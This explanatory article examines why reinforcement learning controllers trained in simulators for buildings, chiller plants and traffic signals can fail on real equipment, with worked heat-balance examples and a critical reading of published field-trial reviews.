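# Field trials of reinforcement learning controllers in traffic signals, buildings and data centers: what they show about sim-to-real failure

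## How a learned controller reaches real equipment, and how it can fail there

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually learns to favor the actions that score well. For about two decades, researchers have applied it to heating systems, the plants that cool offices and data centers, and traffic signals. Ordinary controllers for this equipment follow rules that an engineer wrote in advance, and no engineer can foresee every combination of weather, occupancy and traffic. A program that learns from experience might save energy or shorten queues.

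Most of these programs gain their experience in a simulator, and a controller that performs well there may perform worse on the real system. The difference is the sim-to-real gap. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define it as a subtraction:

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

The symbol π stands for the learned controller, and ψ for any measure of performance, such as energy use or average delay, that the engineer computes the same way in the simulator and in reality. The difference between the simulated and real values of ψ gives the size of a failure but not its cause, and different causes need different repairs. A room may be too cold, for example, because the simulator modeled the building inaccurately, the score rewarded the wrong behavior, the weather was unlike any in training, or a valve stuck.

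### States, actions and rewards

RL researchers usually write a control problem as a Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. The *state* is the situation at the start of a step, in practice a list of sensor readings. The *action* is the command that the controller sends. The *transition* is the rule by which one state leads to the next, given the action; physics and the behavior of drivers or occupants settle it, and the controller has to live with it. The *reward* is the score for the step. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns sensor readings into control actions. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

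r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward for one step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum includes later steps because an action that helps now can do harm later. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of RL for traffic signals, gives the example of clearing one intersection but jamming another as a result.

Learning such a rule takes a great deal of experience. A controller that acts every five minutes gathers only 288 examples a day, and *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023) reports that RL often needs on the order of years of data. Model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with an explicit model, carries out the first step and plans again, needs only days or weeks of data to calibrate its model. Few building owners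 would accept years of trial and error with their heating, so developers train in a simulator, a program that computes the transitions and rewards. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes an alternative, offline RL, in which the program learns from recorded data and tries no actions during training. This removes the need for a simulator, but the policy then depends on what the old controller did while the data were being recorded.

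### Heating, chilled water and traffic lights

A learned policy rarely controls every valve directly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes building control as a stack of layers. Local loops at the bottom open and close valves until a temperature or pressure reaches its setpoint, the target value. A supervisory controller above them chooses the setpoints. A building management system (BMS), the software that monitors and operates the equipment, connects the layers. RL can tune or replace a local loop, but Nagy and colleagues think it is better suited to high-level energy management than to low-level feedback.

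In a house, a supervisory controller can work by setting a single number. The policy in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC* (2025) sent an indoor temperature setpoint to the heat pump, and the manufacturer's own controller ran the equipment to meet it.

The simplest useful simulator of heating treats the building as one room that stores heat and leaks it:

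T(next) = T + (dt/C) × [(Tout − T)/R + Q]

T is the room temperature and Tout the outdoor temperature, both in °C, and dt is the time step in hours. C is the heat capacity, the energy in kilowatt-hours that warms the room by one degree. R is the thermal resistance in °C per kilowatt, which is high for a well-insulated building, and Q is the heater's output in kilowatts. The bracket is the net heat flow into the room. In winter its first term is negative because heat flows outward. The temperature stays constant when Q equals this heat loss, so holding the room at T takes Q = (T − Tout)/R.

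Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give this model in continuous form, with extra terms for heat from sunshine, people and appliances. *Online Optimization for Controlling HVAC Systems* (2026) adds a second temperature, that of the walls, and converts the equations to time steps using forward Euler, as above. This method assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step holds until its end.

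A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building or campus. Its chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move heat from the water returning from the building into a separate loop of condenser water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for such plants. The state is a list of 50 measurements taken every five minutes. The action is a list of twelve values, including water temperature setpoints and the number of pumps to run, and the reward is the negative of the plant's energy use in those five minutes. The transition includes the building management system as well as the machinery, because that system can alter an unsafe action before it reaches the equipment.

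A plant simulator calculates how much heat each machine moves and how that affects the water. Guo and Barooah's (2025) simulator, described in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, takes the commands and the cooling load as inputs, limits each heat exchanger to its capacity, and returns the next water temperatures and the amount of cold water left in the storage tank. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) compared their simulator with data from a real large-scale cooling system.

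A traffic signal is controlled in phases, each a group of compatible movements that get green together. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* (an edition since replaced) sets out the timings for a phase: a minimum green so that the signal does not change before drivers expect it to, a maximum green to limit how long other traffic waits, then yellow and a red clearance interval. It gives 10 to 15 seconds as a typical minimum green on a fast major road. Ordinary controllers are either pre-timed, with fixed durations, or actuated, with detectors in or above the road that call for a green and extend it.

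An RL policy for a traffic signal most often takes queue lengths as input, selects the next phase and its duration, and is rewarded for shorter queues or delays. Its simulator is usually microscopic, so it computes the motion of every vehicle. A car-following model sets each vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and those of other vehicles, and the resulting motion determines queues and delays. Macroscopic simulators treat traffic as a flow with a volume, speed and density, and mesoscopic ones fall between the two. Chen and colleagues name the open-source program SUMO as the most popular in this research. CityFlow, a later program written for RL, runs about twenty times faster than SUMO because it omits much of the detail.

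### Four causes of failure

*Simulator mismatch* is a failure caused by a training model whose transitions differ from the real system's. Guo and Barooah found an example in a chiller model shared by two widely used tools, EnergyPlus and the Modelica Buildings Library. At normal flow, the model predicts that condenser water leaves the chiller at 35°C. When they cut the flow to a tenth of normal, it predicted 90°C. Real condenser water should stay below 48.9°C to protect pipes and towers, and a real condenser would stop taking up heat, leaving the building warm, but the model has no such limit. Ordinary controllers seldom operate near such low flow, so the error did little harm for years. An RL program explores more widely, and in this simulator it could learn that a building stays cool with almost no condenser water.

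Simulators built from logged data can also mistake correlation for causation. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling simulator that based its predictions on the seven most similar moments in the BMS log. The old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot, so on some units the simulator associated open valves with hot rooms and missed the cooling effect of opening a valve. The team dropped the simulator in its second version. Both versions have run only in shadow mode, where the software logs its proposed actions but nobody carries them out.

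*Reward misspecification* is a failure caused by an objective or set of constraints that omits or wrongly weights what operators want. RL controllers in buildings are prone to it. Nagy and colleagues point out that MPC can state a comfort limit as a constraint, while RL normally includes the limit only as a penalty in the reward, so someone has to decide how much weight to give discomfort. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three such errors. A misweighted reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong weights. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to measure the right idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A scope error measures too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. In the paper's simulated highway merge, larger policy networks learned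 to halt the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck. Ali and colleagues anticipated a similar failure in hotels. A bonus for using less energy than the target would have rewarded the controller for keeping a valve closed while comfort collapsed, so they set the bonus to zero.

A third cause, *distribution shift*, arises when real conditions differ from those in the training data. Even if the simulator's physics and the reward are both correct, the policy may fail in states it rarely or never encountered in training. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) measures the difference between test traffic and training traffic using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistic for how much one probability distribution differs from another, and relates it to a signal controller's loss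 of performance.

An *integration fault* occurs outside the learned policy, in sensors, communications or actuation, and corrupts the readings the policy receives or the action the equipment carries out. Chen and colleagues describe loop detectors in the road surface that wear out, cameras that lose accuracy at night and in bad weather, and wireless links that drop or delay data. In the residential heat pump trial, the equipment did not always carry out the action the controller chose. The trial's write-up recommends removing those moments from the data used for further learning, because the controller would otherwise attribute results to actions that never happened.

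*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently, into observation, action, transition and reward gaps. The boundaries between categories are unclear in any scheme. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller loses capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, and regains it at once after cleaning. A model that was accurate when training ended may therefore be wrong six months later. This is better described as distribution shift, though the symptom is a wrong prediction, as with simulator mismatch.

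### A room at 17°C

An invented example shows how different causes can produce the same complaint. A room has a target temperature of 20°C, and the policy must not let it fall below 17°C. It is −10°C outdoors, and in the simulator each kilowatt of heating keeps the room 2.0°C warmer than outdoors (R = 2.0°C per kilowatt). Holding 20°C then takes (20 + 10)/2.0 = 15 kW. The size is realistic. *Data-driven control of micro-climate in buildings* (2020) uses a one-zone model with a 13 kW heater, the same outdoor temperature and a heat loss of 325 watts per degree, compared with 500 in the invented building.

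(a) Suppose the real building has R = 1.8, and the policy sends the planned 15 kW without correcting itself from the room sensor. The room settles at −10 + 1.8 × 15 = 17°C. With the heat capacity from the 2020 model, about 0.56 kWh per degree, the room cools by a quarter of a degree in the first five minutes and is within 0.2°C of 17 after three hours. The simulator predicted no change, so comparing predicted and measured temperatures would reveal the error within minutes, given an accurate sensor.

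(b) Now suppose the model is right, with R = 2.0 in both the model and the real room. Each degree below 20°C saves 1/2.0 = 0.5 kW. The reward subtracts the heater's power in kW and another 0.4 for every degree below 20°C. At 20°C the score is −15. At 17°C the heater uses 13.5 kW and the discomfort penalty is 1.2, so the score is −14.7. Because this is the better score, the policy keeps the room at its lower limit of 17°C. Both terms change linearly with temperature, so the best setting jumps from 17°C to 20°C when the penalty per degree rises above 0.5, with no compromise temperature in between.

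(c) The model and the prices are right, but the training weather never fell below −10°C, and the policy never learned to exceed 15 kW. On a night when it is −13°C, the room needs 33/2.0 = 16.5 kW but gets 15, so it settles at −13 + 2.0 × 15 = 17°C.

Indoor temperature alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, but they can be distinguished by also measuring the outdoor temperature, the heat the policy requested and the heat the heater delivered. Dividing the indoor–outdoor temperature difference by the delivered heat gives an estimate of the real R. The table adds a stuck valve, an integration fault that also ends at 17°C.

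| Cause | Outdoors | Heat requested | Heat delivered | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Simulator mismatch | −10°C | 15 kW | 15 kW | 1.8 |
| (b) Reward misspecification | −10°C | 13.5 kW | 13.5 kW | 2.0 |
| (c) Distribution shift | −13°C | 15 kW | 15 kW | 2.0 |
| Integration fault (stuck valve) | −10°C | 15 kW | 13.5 kW | 2.0 |

Only the mismatch changes the estimate of R. If the reward gives discomfort too little weight, the controller requests too little heat even in familiar weather. On the cold night, the outdoor temperature reading is outside the training range. When the valve is stuck, the heat delivered differs from the heat requested, but without a heat meter this can't be distinguished from the mismatch.

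Another test is to replay the recorded weather in the simulator. In case (a) the simulated room is at 20°C while the real one is at 17°C. In case (b) both are at 17°C, so the sim-to-real gap is zero by Da and colleagues' definition. The controller had already failed in the simulator, and a plot of simulated temperatures would have revealed this before anyone installed the controller in the building.

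Real diagnosis is harder than the table suggests. The estimate of R is valid only once temperatures have settled, and it assumes the heater is the only source of heat. A constant draft that removes 1.5 kW from a building with R = 2.0 also leaves the room at 17°C on 15 kW of heat, so the estimate is again 1.8. Running the heater at a different output can distinguish the two causes. At 10 kW, the room settles 18 degrees above the outdoor temperature if R is 1.8, and 17 degrees above it if there is a draft. Causes can also combine. A discomfort penalty of 0.52 is high enough when lowering the temperature by a degree saves 0.5 kW, but in a building with R = 1.8 it saves 0.56 kW, so a policy that kept learning there would drift down to 17°C.

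In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn against treating either a faulty model or thin data coverage as proof that the environment changed. They consider identifying an unknown source of shift from observed data an open problem. When a field report attributes a failure to one cause without measurements that distinguish between these possibilities, that attribution is a judgment.

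Case (a) also depends heavily on the assumption of no feedback. If the policy sends a setpoint of 20°C instead of 15 kW, the local loop adds heat until the room is warm, and the wrong R causes a higher energy bill or a late start in the morning. Supervisory control does not protect the room in case (b), because the policy sends a setpoint of 17°C and the loop holds the room at that temperature.

### Safeguards, and the ways a trial stops

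Engineers usually put safeguards between a learned policy and the equipment it controls. Action limits restrict the size of a command and how fast it may change. Ali and colleagues' software, for example, lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. Traffic signals have minimum green and clearance times, which will block some commands from a policy trained in a simulator that allows any switch at any moment. Alarms monitor conditions such as room temperature or the loss of a sensor. The baseline controller, the ordinary controller that the RL policy is compared with, can take over if needed. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar arrangement at Google, which checks limits in the cloud and again on site, switches to the backup automatically, and lets operators leave AI control whenever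 they choose.

None of the commands in the 17°C example would trip an ordinary action limit, since 13.5 and 15 kW are normal heat outputs. An alarm set at 18°C would go off in every case but would not show the cause. If a thermostat then takes over and the heater has power to spare, it raises the output to 16.7 kW in case (a), 15 kW in (b) and 16.5 kW in (c), and the room recovers each time. The room does not recover when the valve is stuck, because the thermostat depends on the same valve. A failed takeover therefore suggests an equipment fault, but after a successful one the cause could still be (a), (b) or (c).

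Such a return of control from RL to the baseline controller is a *handback*. It can be automatic or manual, and it is often temporary. For example, a thermostat may take over until an engineer finds the cause and restores the policy. A *pause* suspends the trial itself, for maintenance or other reasons that may be unrelated to the policy. A *scheduled end* is the last day in the trial's plan. Some trials also alternate the two controllers day by day to compare them, as Luo and colleagues did, and those switches are part of the experiment.

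A *rollback* is a decision to stop using the RL controller after a trial had been meant to continue or expand. If the owner of the cold room had planned a second winter with the policy and cancelled it, that would be a rollback. Establishing a rollback requires evidence of both the plan and the decision. A log full of handbacks doesn't provide that evidence, and neither does a paper whose data stop in March. Software engineers also use the word for a smaller change. In Ali and colleagues' system, it means restoring an earlier policy file, so a learned policy still chooses the valve positions.

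## What the published record covers and what it leaves out

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) compiled the most complete list of trials in buildings in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. They looked for every peer-reviewed test of RL or MPC on the heating, ventilation or air conditioning of a real building, including laboratories and test rooms. They searched Google Scholar, Scopus and the publishers' own databases, and kept only the journal version when a trial had also appeared at a conference.

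The 104 papers in the review often left out basic facts. The reviewers had to ask the authors for details on 45 of them, and 26 of the 32 researchers contacted replied. To fill the remaining gaps, the reviewers searched theses and technical reports, and estimated some floor areas with tools such as Google Maps.

### Sixteen papers on RL

The 104 papers describe 206 field tests, 52 in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. Simulation studies far outnumber these papers. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 2,892 papers on RL or MPC for this equipment, and about 4% of them report a field test. For RL alone, the share is 2.4% (16 of 654).

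The 16 RL papers include two commercial papers that tried both RL and MPC. The breakdown by building type counts those two under MPC, so it lists only 14 RL papers: 11 commercial papers with 20 tests, and three residential papers with one test each. The first RL test took place in 2006 at a research facility in Iowa, and the next paper did not appear until 2016.

About 35% of all the papers come from the United States, and only 12 come from Asia. A quarter of the commercial tests took place in laboratories. The tables include no data centers. The counts exclude theses, white papers and technical reports, so they would miss a trial that a company described only on its own website. The tables contain at least one exception to this rule, the chiller-plant paper by Luo and colleagues, which the reviewers cite as a preprint.

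To summarize savings, Khabbazi and colleagues weight each test by its length:

average savings = Σ(savings × days) / Σ(days)

Suppose one test saves 40% over two days and another saves 10% over sixty. The plain average is 25%, while the average weighted by days is (40 × 2 + 10 × 60)/62, or about 11%. Weighting reduces the influence of short, noisy tests. But it also gives a year in one building as much influence as one-week tests in 52 different buildings, and savings may depend heavily on the building.

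### Trial designs that inflate savings

Average savings differ a good deal with the design of the trial, and Khabbazi and colleagues identify three designs that appear to exaggerate them.

In 54 of the 206 tests, researchers ran the new controller in the real building but only simulated the baseline. These tests reported higher average savings than tests with a measured baseline, for both energy and cost and in both homes and commercial buildings, although the samples were too small for a statistical test. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest two reasons. Building models often have errors as large as the 10–20% that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also have to tune the models by hand, and pressure to publish may lead them to favor the new controller unintentionally.

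Model error alone would not produce this pattern. If the baseline controller would have used 100 kWh a day and the new one uses 90, the true saving is 10%. A model that overestimates the baseline by a tenth gives a saving of 20/110, or 18%, and one that underestimates it by a tenth gives zero. The average of the two is 9%, close to the truth. Such errors scatter the results, and they create a bias only if researchers keep tuning until the savings look good, or publish high estimates but not low ones.

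Many other tests controlled only part of a building. In commercial buildings, the weighted average of reported energy savings was 27% for these tests and 13% for tests of whole buildings, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (Mann–Whitney test, p = 0.004). In homes, the averages were closer, at 25% for part of a building and 23% for the whole.

The proposed explanation is heat flow between rooms. If a controller lets one office cool down overnight, heat flows in from the office next door, where the heater then uses more energy. Suppose the first office uses 10 kWh less and its neighbor uses 4 kWh more. The building has saved 6 kWh, but a team that meters only the first office will report 10 kWh. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. The two groups of tests may have differed in other ways, and the reviewers made the comparison before they removed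 the short tests.

Reported savings were also larger in tests shorter than a week. In homes, the weighted average cost saving was 57% in these tests and 22% in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that stored heat explains the difference. Walls, floors and furniture hold heat, and a controller that lets them cool by the end of a test has drawn on heat that the baseline controller used energy to supply.

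A hypothetical house illustrates the size of this effect. It stores 6 kWh of heat per degree Celsius and uses 90 kWh a day. The new controller is no more efficient than the old one, but it lets the house cool by 1°C in the last hours of the test.

| Length of test | Heat normally needed | Heat supplied | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 180 kWh | 174 kWh | 3.3% |
| 30 days | 2,700 kWh | 2,694 kWh | 0.2% |

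The baseline controller later has to replace the missing 6 kWh. A one-day test that ended 3°C cooler would show an apparent saving of 20%. Stored heat can therefore greatly affect the results of the shortest tests, but in a house like this it would not explain most of the gap between 57% and 22%. Chance and selective publication probably also contribute, because short tests are more likely to produce extreme results.

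A long trial can have the same problem if it switches controllers often. Suppose the invented house alternates between the two controllers every day and always ends the new controller's day 1°C cooler. The new controller then uses 84 kWh per day, and the baseline uses 96 kWh because it has to reheat the house. The apparent saving is 12.5%, and running the trial longer does not reduce it.

Luo and colleagues switched between controllers daily for three months at each of two sites. To limit carry-over, they discarded the first two hours of data after each switch. In the invented house, this would remove the reheating from the baseline's total, but the new controller's total would still be 6 kWh too low, leaving an apparent saving of about 7%. Stored heat probably mattered less in their trials, since their policy ran the plants that cool the water and did not set room temperatures.

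### What remains after filtering

Khabbazi and colleagues removed the tests with these three designs, then those with incompletely reported methods. They allowed tests of part of a building if the tests covered more than 1,000 square meters, and excluded tests of whole buildings smaller than 100 square meters.

| Reason for removal | Tests removed | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| (all tests) | | 206 |
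| Simulated baseline | 54 | 152 |
| Small part of a building, or very small building | 70 | 82 |
| Shorter than seven days | 13 | 69 |
| Incomplete reporting | 16 | 53 |

The remaining 53 tests come from 30 papers, or 29% of the original 104. Their weighted average savings are 22% of energy and 16% of cost in homes, and 15% of energy and 13% of cost in commercial buildings. Individual energy results range from a loss of 0.4% to a saving of 60.4%. It is hard to know how much of this range is real variation between buildings, partly because only nine of the 100 papers for which confidence intervals would make sense included them.

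These averages combine RL with MPC, and the average for homes includes no RL results. The three residential RL tests lasted three, five and five days, so the seven-day filter excludes all of them. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC* reports a month-long trial in an occupied house, but it came out a few months too late for the review.

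RL contributes to the commercial average, but how much is unclear. In the review's tables, eight of the 13 commercial RL papers had a measured baseline and a test of at least a week. Four of those eight controlled only a room or an office, which leaves about four that could pass every filter: a school, an office building, a three-story mixed-use building and Luo and colleagues' chiller plants. The mixed-use building's trial lasted 365 days, so it weighs heavily in a duration-weighted average. The 15% average saving therefore comes mostly from MPC results, plus one long RL trial, and isn't a measure of what RL alone saves.

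### Trials without a simulator

Khabbazi and colleagues also write that every RL team in their set trained its policy in a simulator before deploying it. If that were true, all 16 papers would be evidence about the move from simulation to reality.

Luo and colleagues had no adequate simulator of their chiller plants. They started with less than a year of records from the baseline controller, added data that their own policy produced while running the plant, and retrained the policy every day. For each possible action, their neural networks predicted the plant's average energy use over a fixed period ahead and the highest or lowest values that certain sensors would reach. But the networks did not compute the plant's next state from its current one, so the team could not have used them as a simulator.

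An earlier Belgian test is harder to classify. In *Experimental analysis of data-driven control for a building heating system*, Costanzo, Iacovella and colleagues (2015) calculated a policy for an air conditioner from measurements in a laboratory space. Where they had few measurements, they added artificial examples from a neural network that predicted changes in room temperature. They obtained sensible policies within 10 to 20 days. The network was, in a loose sense, a simulator of the room, but they used it to fill gaps in real data, not to prepare a finished policy in advance.

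Luo and colleagues' trials have no sim-to-real gap as Da and colleagues' formula defines it, because there is no simulated performance to subtract the real performance from. Their policy could still fail, for example because the records covered too few situations, but a better simulator would not have fixed such a failure.

### Why the record gives no failure rate

The review's tables contain few bad results. Five of the 90 MPC papers report a range of savings that starts below zero, and none of the 16 RL papers does. Sixteen papers are too few to show that RL fails less often. If RL papers reported losses at the same rate as MPC papers, there would still be about a 40% chance that none of the 16 reported one.

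Some of the tests with missing numbers may have had disappointing results. Khabbazi and colleagues list the experimental savings of nine papers as unreported, and for six of these they could give only a simulated result. Savings can also go unreported for innocent reasons, such as weather that made a fair comparison impossible. One disappointing result they do list is from a 2005 MPC test in Iowa, where savings were negligible in the experiment and 17–27% in simulation.

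Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of all trials, and selective publication distorts both. Khabbazi and colleagues acknowledge that impressive results are generally easier to publish. Suppose researchers run 40 trials and half of them fail. If 16 of the 20 successes reach a journal but only four of the 20 failures do, the published failure rate will be 20% instead of 50%. Nobody appears to have measured what shares of successful and failed building control trials are published, so readers can't correct for the difference.

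Even for published trials, it's often unclear what should count as a failure. The review's tables give the number of days each test lasted, but not the number planned. They also have no columns for handbacks, who noticed a problem, or what the owner did after the test. A five-day test that ended on schedule would look the same in the tables as one planned for a month that the team stopped after five days of complaints.

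Short tests are also unlikely to reveal some kinds of failure. Of the 198 tests with a known length, 59 lasted a month or more, and only 20 of all 206 tests covered both heating and cooling. A policy that works in October may meet unfamiliar conditions in January, and a two-week trial in October will not show this. The published record is therefore likely to understate failures from distribution shift compared with faults that appear on the first day.

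Medical researchers register many clinical trials before they begin, so others can count those that stopped early or went unpublished. There appears to be no such registry for trials of building or traffic controllers, and no systematic survey of abandoned ones. The closest substitute is the open dataset that Khabbazi and colleagues published with their review, along with a checklist for future trials. The checklist includes electricity prices, insulation, climate and the level at which the controller acts. It would be more useful for studying failure if it also included the planned length of the trial, each interruption and the reason the trial ended.

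### Traffic signals

Traffic signals have no equivalent of this review. Chen and colleagues searched Google Scholar for existing reviews of RL for signals, drew four practical challenges from them, and followed citations to papers that discussed those challenges. They focused on RL work published after 2015. This is a reasonable way to survey known difficulties, but it can't show what share of signal controllers were used on real streets.

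Most RL field tests in transport have involved connected and automated vehicles, not roadside equipment, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), so a count of all such tests would not answer the question either. In the largest, in November 2022, researchers put RL controllers in 100 vehicles on a freeway in Nashville to smooth traffic flow. Such tests are evidence about RL on public roads, but a car's controller does not have to deal with worn-out loop detectors or minimum green times.

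The simulation studies of signals have their own baseline problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that researchers often compare RL with fixed-time signals, although actuated signals are the prevailing practice. Suppose the average delay at an intersection is 40 seconds with fixed timing, 32 with actuated control and 30 with RL. RL then reduces delay by 25% compared with fixed timing, but by only 6% compared with the actuated control a city probably already has. Many of these studies also train and test the policy on the same traffic pattern, or on a narrow range of patterns, so they reveal little about how it would perform when demand changes.

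## Building tests of controllers trained in a simulator

No simulator matches its building exactly, so the practical question is which errors do harm. Several teams have modeled a particular room or house, trained a policy in the model, and used it to control the real heating or cooling. Most of these policies kept people comfortable, but it is much less clear how much energy they saved or how much more they would have saved with a better model.

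### An office in Switzerland

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in the summer of 2023 in a 23-square-meter office, used by one or two people, in a research building in Dübendorf. Cold water running through pipes in the concrete ceiling cooled the room, and every five minutes the controller set how far the valve opened. It was meant to keep the room between 22 and 24°C during working hours while using little energy.

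The simulator was a thermal circuit, which extends the one-room heat equation with a second temperature for the ceiling. The team fitted it to 15 days of data from the previous summer. On eight later days, its root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.59°C. A version with a third temperature, for the walls, fitted the first 15 days better but predicted the later days slightly worse. Every version missed sharp temperature peaks in the late afternoon, which the team attributes to unmeasured heat sources such as lights and appliances.

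The team trained the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the reward that will follow. The algorithm also gives a bonus for varied actions so that the policy keeps exploring. In the simulator, the policy used 15% less energy than the rule-based controller that the team judged best. Its temperature violation, the number of degrees outside the allowed range added up over working hours, was 20–26% lower than that of the three rule-based controllers tested.

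In the real office, the team ran that best rule-based controller for six days in late June, then the first policy from 1 to 19 July. The operators then lowered the water temperature by a degree, which raised cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts. The team trained a second policy for the stronger system and ran it from 23 July to 21 August. Compared with the rule-based days, the first policy had 69% less temperature violation and used 9% less cooling. The second had 68% less violation but used more cooling. The paper's summary reports a 68% improvement with no increase in average energy use.

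The 68% therefore compares RL with a real baseline in the same room. Only RL and the one rule-based controller ran in the building, although the later paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) reads as if all the simulated controllers, including MPC, had also run there.

Six days is a short baseline, though, and the two controllers ran in different weather. To adjust for this, Silvestri and colleagues multiplied each day's violations by

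η = (average outdoor temperature / that day's) × (average sunshine / that day's)

The formula doubles the violations for a day with average warmth and half the average sunshine. This correction is crude because violations do not rise in proportion to sunshine. A room can absorb a good deal of sun without passing 24°C, and then exceed the limit quickly. If the six baseline days had little sun, the formula would have made the rule-based controller look worse than it was.

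Comfort improved much more in the real test than in simulation, but the real comparison used 2023 weather and the simulated one used 2022 weather. The difference therefore doesn't show that the simulator underestimated the improvement. The paper doesn't report a simulation with the 2023 weather, which would have allowed a sim-to-real gap to be measured.

The measurements show the policy coping with events its model left out. On 16 August, the occupants opened the door to a cooler room, the temperature dropped sharply, and the policy closed the valve. On hot afternoons, the room's temperature rose about half a degree above the limit with the valve almost fully open, so the ceiling had run out of cooling power and no policy could have done much by then.

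### How feedback absorbs a wrong heat loss

*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Columbia University Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025) describes a test of controllers trained in deliberately inaccurate simulators. Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard built four EnergyPlus models of one residential test house, varying the insulation and air leakage so that the models' heat-loss coefficients differed by roughly 30% from one another. They trained a policy in each model using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of every action on a fixed list and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. All four policies kept the temperature within 1°C of the setpoint, both in simulation and in the real house.

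Feedback explains how this is possible. Suppose a heater supplies a planned amount of heat, Q₀, plus K kilowatts for every degree that the room is below its setpoint. Once temperatures settle, the heat supplied equals the heat lost, and the shortfall is

Tset − T = [U(Tset − Tout) − Q₀] / (U + K)

U is the heat-loss coefficient in kilowatts per degree, or 1/R in the one-room equation. Suppose the setpoint is 20°C, the outdoor temperature is −10°C and the simulator uses U = 0.5, so the planned heat is 15 kW. If the real building loses 30% more heat, U is 0.65 and holding 20°C takes 19.5 kW, which is 4.5 kW more than planned. Without feedback (K = 0), the room settles at about 13°C, or 6.9°C too cold. With K = 5, the shortfall is 4.5/5.65, or 0.8°C, and the room would pass Columbia's test.

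A deep Q-network doesn't calculate this formula, but if it reads the room temperature and has learned to heat more when the room is cold, the effect is similar. The correction needs an accurate sensor and a heater with spare capacity. With a 16 kW heater, the room in this example would settle at 14.6°C whatever the policy did.

The formula does not include the house's thermal mass (its capacity to store heat), which affects how fast the temperature changes but not where it settles. This fits another result from the test. The policies still held the setpoint even though the real house had more thermal mass than the models assumed and so responded to heating at a different speed.

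The result does not show how much energy the policies used. A policy that keeps a room at 19°C and one that keeps it at 21°C both pass a test that allows 1°C either side of a 20°C setpoint. When it is 5°C outdoors, the warmer room loses about 14% more heat, because it is 16°C warmer than the outside air instead of 14°C. That difference is about as large as the 15% that the Swiss office's policy saved in its simulator. The four policies learned different strategies, so their energy use may have differed, but the laboratory reports their temperatures and gives no energy figures.

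Columbia's researchers also expect accuracy to matter more when a controller shifts heating to cheaper hours. For example, a hypothetical house loses 3 kW of heat, has a 6 kW heater, and may warm from 20 to 22°C before electricity becomes expensive. The simulator assumes that the house stores 3 kWh per degree, so the policy starts heating two hours early. The real house stores 6 kWh per degree, so it warms by only one degree in those two hours. The heater can then stay off for two expensive hours, but it could have stayed off for four if heating had started four hours early. The temperature stays within limits either way, so a comfort test wouldn't reveal the lost saving.

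Manjavacas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulation. They trained a policy on a well-built house in Stockholm and ran it unchanged in versions with leakier walls, worse windows and aged materials. Average comfort violations stayed near 0.1°C in most versions and reached about 0.5°C in the worst, while energy use rose in all of them. Some of that rise was unavoidable because a leaky house needs more heat. To measure how much came from training on the wrong model, the team would have needed to compare the policy with one trained on the leaky house.

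### When the model gets the effect of an action wrong

Feedback helps only if the policy has learned the right response to what it measures. In *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Guo, Fu and colleagues found a case in which it had not. They used a detailed Modelica simulation of a one-room building in Chicago in place of a real building, trained simpler models on data from that simulation, and trained cooling policies in the simpler models. The policies chose one of 50 fan speeds every 15 minutes.

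The first model using LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, had an RMSE of only 0.94°C on a test day. But when the fan ran slowly, the model predicted lower room temperatures than the virtual building produced. The policy trained in the model therefore tended to slow the fan while the virtual building overheated. A sensor can't correct this kind of error, because the policy has learned that slowing the fan is safe.

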